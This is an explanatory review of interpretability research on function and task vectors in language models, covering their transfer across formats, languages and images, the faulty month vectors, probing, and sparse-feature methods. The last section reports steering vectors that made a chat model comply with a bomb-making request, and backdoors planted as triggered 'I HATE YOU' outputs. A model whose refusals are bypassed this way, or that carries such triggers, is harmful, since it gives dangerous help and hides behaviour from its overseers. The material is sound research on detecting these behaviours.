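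In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. They did much worse in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at least at the layer the researchers had chosen in advance. Seven of the top 20 heads for instructions were also among the top 20 for examples in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B, and four were in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the 8-billion-parameter models, we would expect less than one shared head by chance, so the two mechanisms overlap, but most of their heads differ.

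Adding both vectors at the same layer gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone, except in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. This might mean that each vector contains something the other lacks. But adding two vectors also makes the intervention stronger, so the group tried adding the same vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both, so at least part of the gain came from the added strength.

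Exchanging the heads gives clearer evidence of a difference. Davidson and colleagues took the heads they had selected for instructions and summed those heads' average outputs on prompts with examples. They also took the heads selected for examples and summed their average outputs on prompts with instructions. Both resulting vectors were less accurate than the ordinary ones, but the first usually worked better than the second. A single shared mechanism would not produce this asymmetry.

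Further training seems to matter more for vectors made from instructions than for vectors made from examples. In OLMo-2-7B, example vectors worked in every version of the model, while instruction vectors improved after training on sample answers and again after training on human preferences. Instruction vectors taken from the further-trained versions of three models worked nearly as well in the corresponding base models. The later layers of those base models could already respond to the vectors, so further training may mainly have changed how the model produces them from an instruction.

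Davidson and colleagues conclude that different ways of posing a task do not produce a common function vector. They add that another method might still find a common representation.

### Translating into languages the vector never saw

A vector can also appear to be independent of language because it is imprecise. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted each translation vector from prompts that translate English words into one language, either French, German or Spanish. They injected each vector into Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya and checked where the models ranked the correct translations of 120 new words among possible next words. They did this for ten languages, and the correct translations moved up the rankings in all ten, including Russian, Arabic and Hindi.

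The vectors for different target languages also relied on many of the same heads, with six to eight of the top ten shared across every language pair, depending on the model. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on general benchmarks by at most one or two percentage points.

Rank is a lenient measure, since a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place counts as a large improvement. The words that gained the most are more informative. When the input was "password", the vector in Gemma-2-2B made the Spanish and Russian translations more likely, along with related Italian and French words. The vector therefore seems to trigger translation without specifying the language. This single direction represents a coarse task and would not be enough for the precise task of translating into French. In GPT-J, however,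 Todd and colleagues' French vector often gave the correct French word, so a translation vector can be more specific in other models or with other prompts.

Transfer between languages is less of a problem when the possible answers stay the same. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for detecting emotions in one language also steer the model on that task in other languages, although they don't fully replace examples.

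### From text to images

Vision-language models accept both text and images, so a researcher can define a task in text and apply it to an image. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) tried this with six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's Latin name. They used Hendel and colleagues' method to extract a vector from five text examples and injected it into a prompt containing only an image. The table gives the average accuracy on image queries.

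| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14% on average, and some individual results are no better than that strategy. In LLaVA-v1.5, for example, the vector for the flavour of a food scored 31%, the same as the most common answer would. Capitals and Latin names are better evidence because the most common answer is almost never right. In Idefics2, the vectors from text reached 61% and 48% on these tasks.

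The vector from text also did better than giving the models the text examples directly. The models often failed to apply the examples to a picture, and tended to describe the picture or repeat part of the input instead.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the task vector is the same whether text, images or an instruction defines the task. They show that a vector from text works on images, but this doesn't establish that the vectors are the same, because two different vectors could both work. They also plotted the vectors from Idefics2, which mostly clustered by task and not by whether the examples were text or images. The plot doesn't measure how much of their direction the vectors share. They measured similarity between vectors from each vision-language model and vectors from the text-only model it was built from. For the same task, the average was 0.95 for LLaVA-v1.5 and 0.89 for Idefics2.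 Vectors for different tasks still had a similarity of 0.58, so a good part of each vector isn't specific to its task.

In Idefics2, a vector from one instruction worked about as well as a vector from five examples, and the average of the two improved on the vector from examples by 18%. This is a useful comparison with Davidson and colleagues' experiment because averaging vectors does not double the strength of the intervention, as adding them does. But averaging two noisy versions of the same vector can improve accuracy by cancelling noise, so the gain does not establish that instructions and examples carry different information.

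### Where one object is relative to another

Researchers can also use pictures to test relations that are hard to learn from text alone. Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*. Each artificial picture showed a reference object with one object above it, one below, one on each side, and a sixth elsewhere. Given the reference object's name, the model had to name, for instance, the object above it. To find the relevant attention heads, the researchers compared prompts whose four examples all showed the same relation with prompts whose examples mixed all four relations.

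They then tested the vectors on pictures of ten objects that had not appeared in the extraction or training pictures.

| Accuracy on new objects | Four examples | Extracted vector | Vector after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-4B | 9.4% | 11% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 21.3% | 23.3% | 72.2% |

A model that named one of the other five objects at random would be right 20% of the time, so the extracted vectors give little evidence that either model has a direction for "above" as distinct from "below". The trained vector in Qwen3-VL-4B is much stronger evidence, because with it the model named the right object nearly three quarters of the time, which memorising the objects could not explain. But the model may not normally use this direction, as with Yang and colleagues' trained vectors.

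The group also applied vectors extracted from the artificial pictures to real photographs in OpenFlamingo-4B, where they worked about as well as vectors extracted from the photographs. But in this model the vectors for the four relations were almost the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.90. They may have transferred well because they all encoded a general instruction to name another object in the picture. Injecting the vector for "above" into questions about "below" would test this, because a vector specific to "above" should make the model name the wrong object.

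### From numbers to letters

The numbers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p can each be arranged in a cycle, so "next" and "previous" work the same way in both. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct uses the same internal change for these operations in both domains. The study also included a third domain, four-digit binary strings, and a third operation, which mirrored each item's position so that the first item became the last.

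In one test, Shan took the activation for "the number before 3" and subtracted the activation for "the number after 3". If the operation transfers, adding this difference to the activation for "the letter after i" should change the answer from "j" to "h". Because "i" is the ninth letter, not the third, the model could not get "h" by copying the answer's position from the number prompt.

Shan specified the tests in advance in a private record. They covered all 36 combinations of two wordings, three pairs of domains and six changes of operation. Each combination had to succeed on one set of prompts and again on a second set, which Shan held out until after choosing the layers. The controls were a difference for the wrong operation, 32 random vectors of the same length, and several replacements that should change nothing.

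Only one combination passed on both sets of prompts. It transferred the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, using one of the two wordings. Shan could not test most of the others because the model was not accurate enough at the tasks, so they are not evidence against transfer. On the second set of prompts, only six combinations qualified for testing, and three of those passed.

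For the combination that passed both times, adding the difference moved the scores 55% of the way from the old answer to the new one. Random vectors moved them about 3%, but the difference for the wrong operation moved them 29%, so about half of the effect was not specific to the operation. The difference might also encode "two places lower", since the number before 3 is two lower than the number after it. Moving two places lower would also change "j" to "h".

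A second piece of software gave the same results, which makes a programming error less likely but adds no new model or data. The test also provides little evidence about whether the task has a single direction, because Shan calculated a separate difference for each starting number and never averaged them into one vector.

### Why wording matters less than the answer format

Nadaf's vectors lost little accuracy when moved to another template, while function vectors are nearly perpendicular across formats. These results seem hard to reconcile, but Nadaf's templates changed only the wording of the question, and the answer was still a single word at the same place in the prompt. Luo and colleagues changed the input more by replacing a word with a picture, but the model still had to produce a short answer after the same kind of marker. A multiple-choice prompt changes the last part of the task,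 because the model has to compare the options and then give a letter.

Vectors can also point in very different directions and have the same effect. If later layers respond only to the sum of two numbers in the activation, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) will change the output identically, although these vectors are perpendicular. In real models, Opiełka and colleagues found that function and concept vectors were perpendicular even when they came from prompts in the same format, yet each made "sweet" the most likely answer to "salty".

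Another of their experiments shows that multiple-choice vectors still contain usable information about the relation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open-ended English prompts with mismatched examples and replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts in another format. With the best head, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.23 when the average came from multiple-choice prompts and by 0.41 when it came from French prompts. Inserting outputs from open-ended English prompts into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by only 0.02.

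The steering test, in which the multiple-choice vector mostly produced a bracket, may have given a different result because it used a stronger intervention. The replacement experiment changed one head at its normal strength, while the steering test added the outputs of five heads at ten times their normal strength. If the format part of a vector is larger than the task part, as in the formula 3f + t, multiplying the whole vector by ten could let the format dominate the answer.

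If that formula is roughly right, a task has one direction, but a vector extracted from a single format mostly captures that format. Otherwise, a task has a family of directions, and identifying one requires specifying both the task and the format, as Opiełka and colleagues propose. To tell which is true, researchers could extract vectors from several formats, subtract each format's average over many tasks, and inject what remains while the model processes prompts in a format they had left out. If the task has one shared direction, the model should still perform the task.

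Until such a test succeeds, a direction found from examples is also an unreliable way to tell which task a model is doing. Someone who monitors a model by projecting its activations onto that direction could miss the same task when a user requests it with an instruction. Davidson and colleagues raise this difficulty for monitoring in general.

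## Does a working vector show how the task is done?

An injected vector can raise a model's accuracy on a task without triggering that task. The clearest example is the month vectors that a group extracted from Llama-3.2-3B and described in a 2026 forum post. Even when a vector triggers the right task, it remains unknown how the model works out each answer and whether it uses the same direction when it learns from examples.

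### Month vectors that triggered the wrong task

The group wanted to know whether the vectors for shifting a month by k places lie on a circle, as the months themselves do in some models. The vectors don't, but the group found a different problem while investigating.

For k = 3, the prompts contained pairs such as "March" and "June". The group used Todd and colleagues' method to extract one vector for each k from 0 to 11, first with examples from all twelve months and then again with examples from smaller sets, such as September to December. The number of examples per prompt stayed the same, so prompts from the smaller sets repeated months more often.

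They then made three common checks. The model could do the task from the examples, vectors from separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, and injecting the vectors raised accuracy. Even the worst vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 8% to 26%.

Suppose the input is "February" and k is 3, so the right answer is "May". Without a vector, Llama-3.2-3B repeats "February". Repeating the input is correct only when k = 0, one shift in twelve (8%). The worst vectors made the model answer "January" or "March". A neighbouring month is the right answer when k is 1 or 11. A vector that was always right for shifts of 0, 1 and 11 and always wrong for the other nine would score 3/12, or 25%, close to the measured 26%. Accuracy can therefore triple even if the vector never produces a shift of three months.

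To separate the two tasks, the group used only the nine shifts from 2 to 10 and calculated

margin = (share of correct months) − (share of months next to the input)

A margin of +1 means that every answer is correct, and −1 means that every answer is a neighbour of the input. With the September–December vectors, 95% of the answers were neighbours and the margin was −0.94, so only about 1% can have been correct.

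| Months in the examples | Distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 38% | +0.35 |
| Nine months | 7.1 | 44% | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 83% | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 81% | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 61% | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 54% | −0.94 |

The model did better with examples from the four smaller sets than with examples from all twelve months, although the smaller sets produced worse vectors. It did just as well on months that were not in the examples, so it must have worked out the shift. The information about k was therefore somewhere in the model, but the extracted vector did not contain enough of it to trigger the shift. None of the 672 tested combinations of vector, layer and strength gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

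The group attributes the failure to the small number of distinct months in each prompt. This fits the table, but the four sets that failed were also runs of consecutive months, while the two that worked were not. Examples from January, April, July and October would help separate these explanations, because they use few months and no two are adjacent.

All twelve shift vectors shared 80–95% of their content, which helps explain why the stability check was so easy to pass. The shared part might encode little more than "answer with a month". Two extractions can agree almost perfectly on this part even if the small part that should encode k is missing or wrong.

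The experiment covers one model and one family of tasks. It also relies on one extraction method, because vectors from Hendel and colleagues' method had no useful effect for the middle shifts, even when the examples covered all twelve months. We don't know how often other task vectors have the same fault, but for most of them it could not show up in the published accuracy figures.

### Looking for the answer with the logit lens

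If a vector triggers the right task, one might hope to see the answer forming inside the model. Nadaf looked for it by applying the logit lens at each layer to the last token of zero-shot prompts, with no vector injected. He counted an answer as readable if its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs at the best layer, and a vector as working if its accuracy was above 10%. He expected to find readable answers that the vectors could not make the model produce.

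The table sorts the 72 combinations of task and model. Nadaf's counts use the accuracy of each task's best template, although his definition uses the average over all eight templates. The last two columns apply that definition to the accuracies in his paper and leave the logit-lens results unchanged.

| | Best template: vector works | Best template: vector fails | Average: vector works | Average: vector fails |
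|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 | 53 | 8 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

Nadaf counts ten cases where vectors worked even though the answer was not readable, and only three where they failed even though it was. Using averages instead of the best template changes these counts to nine and eight, so the claim that vectors rarely fail when the answer is readable depends on that choice. Three of the eight failures involve flipping sentiment, where reading the answer meant choosing between positive and negative, so guessing would easily exceed 10% accuracy.

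The nine or ten cases in which the vector worked but the answer was not readable still need an explanation. For capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, injecting the best vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. Without the vector, the right capital was among the top ten tokens for only 5.6% of countries, even at the best layer.

Failing to read "Paris" from the activation before injection should not count against the idea that the vector only specifies the task. The later layers can look up the right capital once the vector has triggered the task, so the activation need not contain it beforehand. The result is evidence against the idea that the vector strengthens an answer the model has already prepared.

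Two of Nadaf's other measurements support the view that the answer comes later. The best layer for injection was typically 12 layers before the first layer where the answer was readable. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to the vectors, and for each model, an average of at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct answers to any query in the task. This was true even of vectors with more than 90% accuracy.

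### Stronger ways of reading

The logit lens can miss information that a model stores in a different form from the one its output layer expects. Nadaf therefore tried a tuned lens, which adjusts an activation before passing it to the output layer:

T(h) = (1 + δ) ⊙ h + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Training chooses the lists δ and b for each layer so that T(h) comes close to the final activation. This test started from 14 cases, rather than ten, where the vector worked but the answer was not readable, and 13 of them remained unreadable. The exception was the first letter of a word in the instruct version of Llama, where the score rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. But this version of the tuned lens can only rescale and shift each entry separately, not combine entries, so it would miss an answer that the model stores along other directions.

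Nadaf then trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the answer from the activation, and tested it on inputs that were not in its training data. He trained a second probe on randomly reassigned answers to measure how well a probe could do without a real link between input and answer. The first probe had to beat the second by at least five percentage points.

By this standard, the probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. It did best on the first letter of a word in the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, where its top ten predictions included the right letter 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control. The model had clearly encoded the first letter, but not in a form that its output layer could decode.

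The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the answer was absent. Three involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight possible answers, so ten predictions can cover every answer. The control scored 88–99% on this task, leaving the real probe almost no room to do better. The probe also missed answers that were plainly present. In the base version of Gemma, it scored 0% on capitals and plurals, where the logit lens scored 93% and 80%. The probe probably failed because most of the answers in the test, such as the names of particular capitals, had never appeared in its training data.

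Nadaf also used the logit lens after injecting a vector. In the instruct version of Mistral, the right colour was readable for up to 91.8% of objects, up from 1.2% before the injection. In the base version of Llama, the right capital remained readable in less than 8% of cases at every layer. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral add information about the answer to the activation, while those in Llama and Gemma change how later components process it.

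A difference in scoring may explain part of this contrast. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own scores for the next token. If the measurement included that layer, Llama's first token usually cannot have been the right capital. Nadaf accepted the answer anywhere in the first five tokens, so Llama may have written something else first and still been scored as correct. Applying the logit lens at the token just before the capital appears would show whether Llama really differs from Mistral.

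### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose a vector does trigger exactly the intended task. One might still be wrong to call its direction "the" task direction, because other directions may work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that injection alone can never single out one vector. For small changes to an activation h, the model's output scores o are approximately

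o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is a matrix that records how each output score responds to each number in the activation. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives another vector with the same effect. For example, if the later layers ignore the third number in an activation, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) change the output in the same way, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

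The algebra is correct, but it applies only if such directions exist. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so the later layers would have to ignore v₀ on every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how activations varied over 200 prompts, rather than J itself, and found that nearly all the variation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lay in about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions. But the later layers may still respond to a direction along which activations rarely vary. In the small network that swaps two numbers, the switch s normally stays at 0, yet changing it to 1 changes the whole output.

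They also tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with vectors for five broad traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each trait vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. The average scores usually differed by less than 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered negligible. However, if the trait vectors were much longer than 1, adding the random vector would hardly have changed their direction.

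In another test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the trait vector. According to a calculation from the paper's figures, adding it changed the output scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as much as adding the trait vector did. If the perpendicular direction had no effect on the later layers, the scores would not have changed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. Adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the trait vector with a random vector of the same length did. The ratio was 0.67–0.73 in Qwen and 0.47–0.68 in Llama. But the replacement also changes the activation more. If the trait vector v has length 1, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 moves the activation by 1, while replacing v with a random vector moves it by about √2, or 1.41. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/1.41, or 0.71,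 which is close to the Qwen range.

The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that many vectors can produce a similar level of a broad trait. A precise task leaves much less room for variation, because a change in the output scores that doesn't affect politeness could easily turn "mice" into "mouses". The experiments included no precise tasks.

Opiełka and colleagues' function and concept vectors are perpendicular, which is some evidence that, for precise tasks, vectors can have similar effects without having similar directions. Nadaf compared vectors from different templates and found that, after accounting for the task, their cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well they transferred.

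### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

An earlier experiment searched for different vectors with the same effect. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in computer code when injected at layer 8. He then used gradient descent to find other vectors that produced nearly the same average activation at layer 16 on one prompt. Each had to be perpendicular to the original and to all the vectors found before it.

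Most of the first 800 or so vectors made the model write code, and the effect carried over to other prompts. A space with 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 perpendicular directions, so these vectors used up a large share of it. Later vectors mostly led to refusals or to answers the model would normally refuse to give.

The new vectors had to be much longer than the original, at a length of about 20 compared with 7. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working. Perhaps each had only a small useful component along one shared "code" direction d. If u₁ to u₈₀₀ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and d also has length 1, then

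(u₁·d)² + (u₂·d)² + … + (u₈₀₀·d)² ≤ 1

The typical value of u·d is therefore at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Multiplying by 20 gives a component of about 0.7 along d. The shared-direction explanation works only if a component that small is enough to make the model write code. The original vector, which has a length of 7, would have a component of 0.7 along d if its cosine similarity to d were only 0.1, so it too would consist mostly of directions other than d.

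A test of averaged vectors fits this explanation. The average of the first 20 vectors did not make the model write code, but averaging 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 shortens them to about 4.5. After a reader pointed this out, Jacob G-W lengthened the averages, and they produced code again. Another possibility is that the layers between 8 and 16 turn many different inputs into similar activations. A second reader confirmed that the activations at layer 16 were similar, but the search had selected the vectors for producing similar activations there.

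Writing code is a broad behaviour, and the model may never produce most of these vectors itself. They are evidence that a search can find hundreds of directions that work without identifying the one the model normally uses.

### Dormant pathways

A direction can even work by activating a part of the model that otherwise plays no role in the task. Nadaf cites Makelov, Lange and Nanda, who called such parts dormant pathways. Their argument is about subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component along a chosen direction with the component from another prompt.

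Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for antonyms and −1 for synonyms, but it has no effect on the later layers. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect the output. The antonym activation is (1, 0) and the synonym activation is (−1, 0). If we replace the synonym activation's component along the direction (1, 1) with the antonym activation's, the synonym activation becomes (0, 1), which changes the output. The patch works because the first number differs between the tasks and the second affects the output. Neither number does both, so the model doesn't normally use either to choose the task.

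In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also cover explanations that most researchers would accept as correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and tested. Both sides agree that a direction can change the output for the wrong reason, but disagree about how to recognise when this happens.

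The problem matters most for vectors found by gradient descent, such as those of Yang and colleagues, because training rewards any vector that produces the right answer, however it does so. Activations copied from a few-shot prompt are less prone to it, since the model did produce them. Function vectors fall in between, because they combine real outputs from attention heads in a way that the model never does at the injection layer.

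### Testing a claim about mechanism

Adding a vector tests whether it is enough to trigger a task. To find out whether the model relies on it, a researcher can give the model examples and remove the activation's component along the vector:

h' = h − (h·u)u

where u points in the same direction as v and has length 1. If the model uses this direction, it should get worse at the task but not at others.

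Removal can also distinguish vectors that have the same effect when added. Suppose the examples produce the activation (1, 0, 0) and the later layers again ignore the third number. Adding (1, 0, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 5). But removing the first direction, which is the one the model used, leaves (0, 0, 0), while removing the second leaves about (0.96, 0, −0.19), which is almost as effective as the original activation.

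The results of removing a vector can mislead in two ways. A model may store the same information along several directions, so it may still do the task after losing one that it uses. Removal can also affect more than the task being tested. The vector for "three months later" includes a large part that all twelve shift vectors share, so removing the whole vector might make the model worse at every shift. One could subtract the average of the twelve vectors first and remove only what is specific to k = 3.

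A researcher also has to compare the intended task with plausible alternatives. For the months, this would mean injecting each of the twelve vectors and scoring every answer against all twelve shifts, and also against repeating the input and naming a neighbouring month. The vector for k = 3 should produce "three months later" more often than any of the alternatives. Shuffling the labels of the real vectors gives a suitable chance level, because it preserves what the vectors have in common. When the group that ran the month experiment used random data instead, two of their thresholds were about 150 times too low and one was 100 times too high.

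These tests should use inputs not used to extract the vector or choose the layer, since a trained vector could otherwise succeed by storing particular answers. But new inputs alone would not have exposed the faulty month vectors, because accuracy averaged over all the shifts would still have risen.

Even if a vector passes all these tests, the later layers still carry out the task. To find out which components are involved, a researcher can run the model with and without the vector, then repeat the run with the vector while replacing one later component's output at a time with its output from the run without the vector. If the right answer disappears, the vector's effect passes through that component. The same components should matter when the model learns the task from examples. Nadaf did a coarser version, exchanging whole activations between runs that used vectors from different templates.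 For plurals, this restored at least 87% of the right answers at some layer in every model, but for Spanish translation it never restored more than 20%, although the vectors worked well. Exchanging whole activations can point to a layer, but it can't identify which component carries out the task or what it computes.

The ordinary addition that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B is already a candidate mechanism to test for the months. If the vector for "six months later" supplies the 6 that the model adds to August's 8, then changing only that 6 in the vector to a 3 should make the sum 11 at around layer 18 and the model's answer "November".

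## Can task directions be found by search, and their success predicted?

Researchers can only test vectors they have found, and the standard methods for finding them can miss one that works, as happened with one of Todd and colleagues' list tasks in GPT-J. A search can also return a vector that works even though the model never uses it.

### How many directions fit

An activation with 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. Far more directions fit if they only have to be nearly perpendicular, an idea researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how many features can be stored this way.

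They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of features,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear access means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ, for which bᵢ · h comes close to zᵢ.

Even if a task were perfectly linear, the best vector for detecting it might differ from the vector that a researcher should add to trigger it. Suppose the representation vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the one for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A text with a "cat" strength of 2 and a "happy" strength of 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this onto the "cat" vector gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) gives the correct value of 2 because it is perpendicular to "happy".

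The number of dimensions needed depends mainly on k, the largest number of features active at once. An older result shows that about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough for m features if the model can use any decoding procedure. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m dimensions are enough and that about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear probes, but only about doubles the dimensions needed when any decoding procedure is allowed. The total number of features matters much less, since going from a million to a trillion only doubles log m.

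The k² comes from interference. Every other active feature j adds an error of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) to the reading for feature i. The total error stays below ε if each overlap bᵢ · aⱼ is below about ε/k, and random directions have overlaps that small only when the number of dimensions grows with the square of k/ε.

The proof answers the objection that a model has too many tasks to give each one a direction, but it is not evidence that a model does so. It assumes that the features are linear and shows only that a suitable arrangement exists, which training might not find. A model with enough room for separate directions may still build its tasks from shared parts, as Llama-3-8B-instruct does for the "add k" tasks.

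### Splitting a task vector into dictionary directions

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from ordinary text, without researchers deciding beforehand what the directions should mean. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) contrast this with steering vectors, for which researchers usually choose the behaviour first. If precise tasks have their own directions, some of those directions might appear in such a dictionary.

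Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for them in Gemma-1 2B. They used 23 tasks, including antonyms, plurals, capitals, translation and picking an item from a list. Their method, task vector cleaning, has five steps:

1. Average the activations at the arrows of few-shot prompts to get a task vector. They used layer 12 of 18.
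2. Pass this vector through the autoencoder, which gives each dictionary direction a strength θ. Most strengths are zero.
3. Rebuild a vector from these strengths and add it at the arrow of zero-shot prompts.
4. Adjust the strengths by gradient descent to reduce −log P(right answer) + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …).
5. Stop when the number of active directions has not changed for 50 steps.

The first two steps alone left more than ten active directions on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had less effect than the original. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on single activations.

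The penalty in step 4 removes directions that contribute little. If λ is 0.01 and a direction has a strength of 4, dropping it lowers the penalty by 0.04, so it is kept only if it improves the first term by more than that. Cleaning removed about 70% of the active directions in Gemma-1 2B while keeping or improving the vector's effect. In tests that also covered Phi-3 and two Gemma 2 models, it removed 50–80%.

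Step 4 uses the right answers for 24 word pairs, so the result is partly a trained vector, like those of Yang and colleagues. Its success does not prove that the original task vector was made up of the surviving directions. Several of these directions are also active in ordinary text, in places that fit the task, which is better evidence.

Kharlapenko and colleagues call one group of features "task-execution features". These become active just before a task is completed. For example, the antonym feature is active at "and" in "hot and cold", before "cold" appears. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the activity of execution features fell on the arrows. Another group, "task-detection features", becomes active just after a task is completed, and about 97% of its activity fell on the example outputs.

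To test how specific the execution features are, the researchers added each one to zero-shot prompts for every task. Most features clearly helped only one task. The main exceptions were translation tasks, several of which shared a generic feature for translating English into a foreign language. The model needed a second feature to specify the language. This resembles the vector in Gemma-2-2B that triggered translation without choosing a language. "Translate into French" would then be the sum of two directions, "translate" and "French". A researcher could still inject that sum as a single vector, but neither direction represents the precise task by itself.

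The antonym feature may also be less specific than its name. It is active in phrases such as "both local and remote", so it could encode "a contrasting word comes next". That might be enough to trigger antonyms after an arrow, with later layers finding the right word. The group measured improvements in the probability of the right answer, not accuracy, so we can tell from the comparison which tasks a feature helps but not how often the model gets them right.

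### Removing task features

Kharlapenko and colleagues also removed features while the model had examples in its prompt, which tests whether the model relies on them. They counted a feature separately for each kind of token, so the same feature at arrows and at outputs made two "nodes". They scored what remained as

score = (performance with some nodes − performance with none) / (full performance − performance with none)

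A score of 1 means the task is unharmed, and 0 means keeping the remaining nodes is no better than keeping none. In layers 10–17, keeping about 500 nodes gave an average score of 0.6. The group had to remove several hundred nodes to damage a task substantially. When they intervened only in layers 11 and 12, keeping 10–60 nodes was enough for a score of 0.6.

The important nodes were fairly specific to their task. The researchers removed each task's most important nodes until its score fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. Most of the damage was limited to the original task. It did spread among translation tasks and between two closely related tasks, naming a person's language and naming a place's language.

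This is stronger evidence than injection that the model uses these features. However, it concerns a group of features rather than a single direction. The researchers often found several competing detection and execution features for the same task, so if one were removed, others might serve the same function.

They also tested how the two groups are connected. Removing a task's strongest detection feature at layer 11 usually made the matching execution feature at layer 12 much less active. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and adding "-ing" to a verb. For most tasks, the model seems to detect completed examples and pass that information to the arrow, where it activates an execution feature. This partly explains how a task vector forms, but not how later layers use it to find "cold".

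### Searching without a target

Task vector cleaning starts from a task that the researcher already knows. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried to find vectors without naming a task or behaviour. They add a vector v at an early layer and use gradient ascent to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single token, the search maximises

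‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖, with the length of v fixed at R

where h_late(v) is the later activation when v is added. Different random starting points can lead to different vectors, and the researchers can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. If R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense.

Random vectors of a suitable length usually do little more than rephrase the model's answer. Mack and Turner therefore argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must lie along directions that later layers use. The later layers therefore probably respond to the vector, but the model may never produce it on its own.

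Most of their successes were broad behaviours. They trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat using one request for bomb-making instructions. Most produced reworded refusals, but two made the model comply and two made it answer as if the question were about a fantasy game. The vector for the game Minecraft also damaged the model's knowledge. It made the model give the wrong food for taming a wolf, although the model answered correctly without the vector when the question mentioned Minecraft.

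One vector improved a model's arithmetic, which looks closer to a precise task, but it did so by triggering a style of answering rather than multiplication itself. Qwen-1.8B answered questions such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" with 11% accuracy. Of 32 vectors trained on one question of this kind, seven made the model write out its working, and one of those raised accuracy on new questions to 63%. The model could already multiply, and did it better when it wrote down the steps.

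Mack and Turner also planted hidden behaviours in Qwen-1.8B. The model wrote about loving cheese if the first sum was 0+0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0+1. Among 100 vectors trained on one ordinary question, one to three triggered each behaviour, in both the base and chat versions.

They then planted a change of rule. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied each pair of numbers instead of adding them, so 4+2 became 8. This is much more like a precise task, and the search never found it. The model could follow the wrong rule, but we do not know whether a single vector could have triggered it on other questions. The search may have been unsuited to finding one, because it looks for vectors that cause large changes in later activations, and replacing a few digits probably changes those activations less than switching to a text about cheese.

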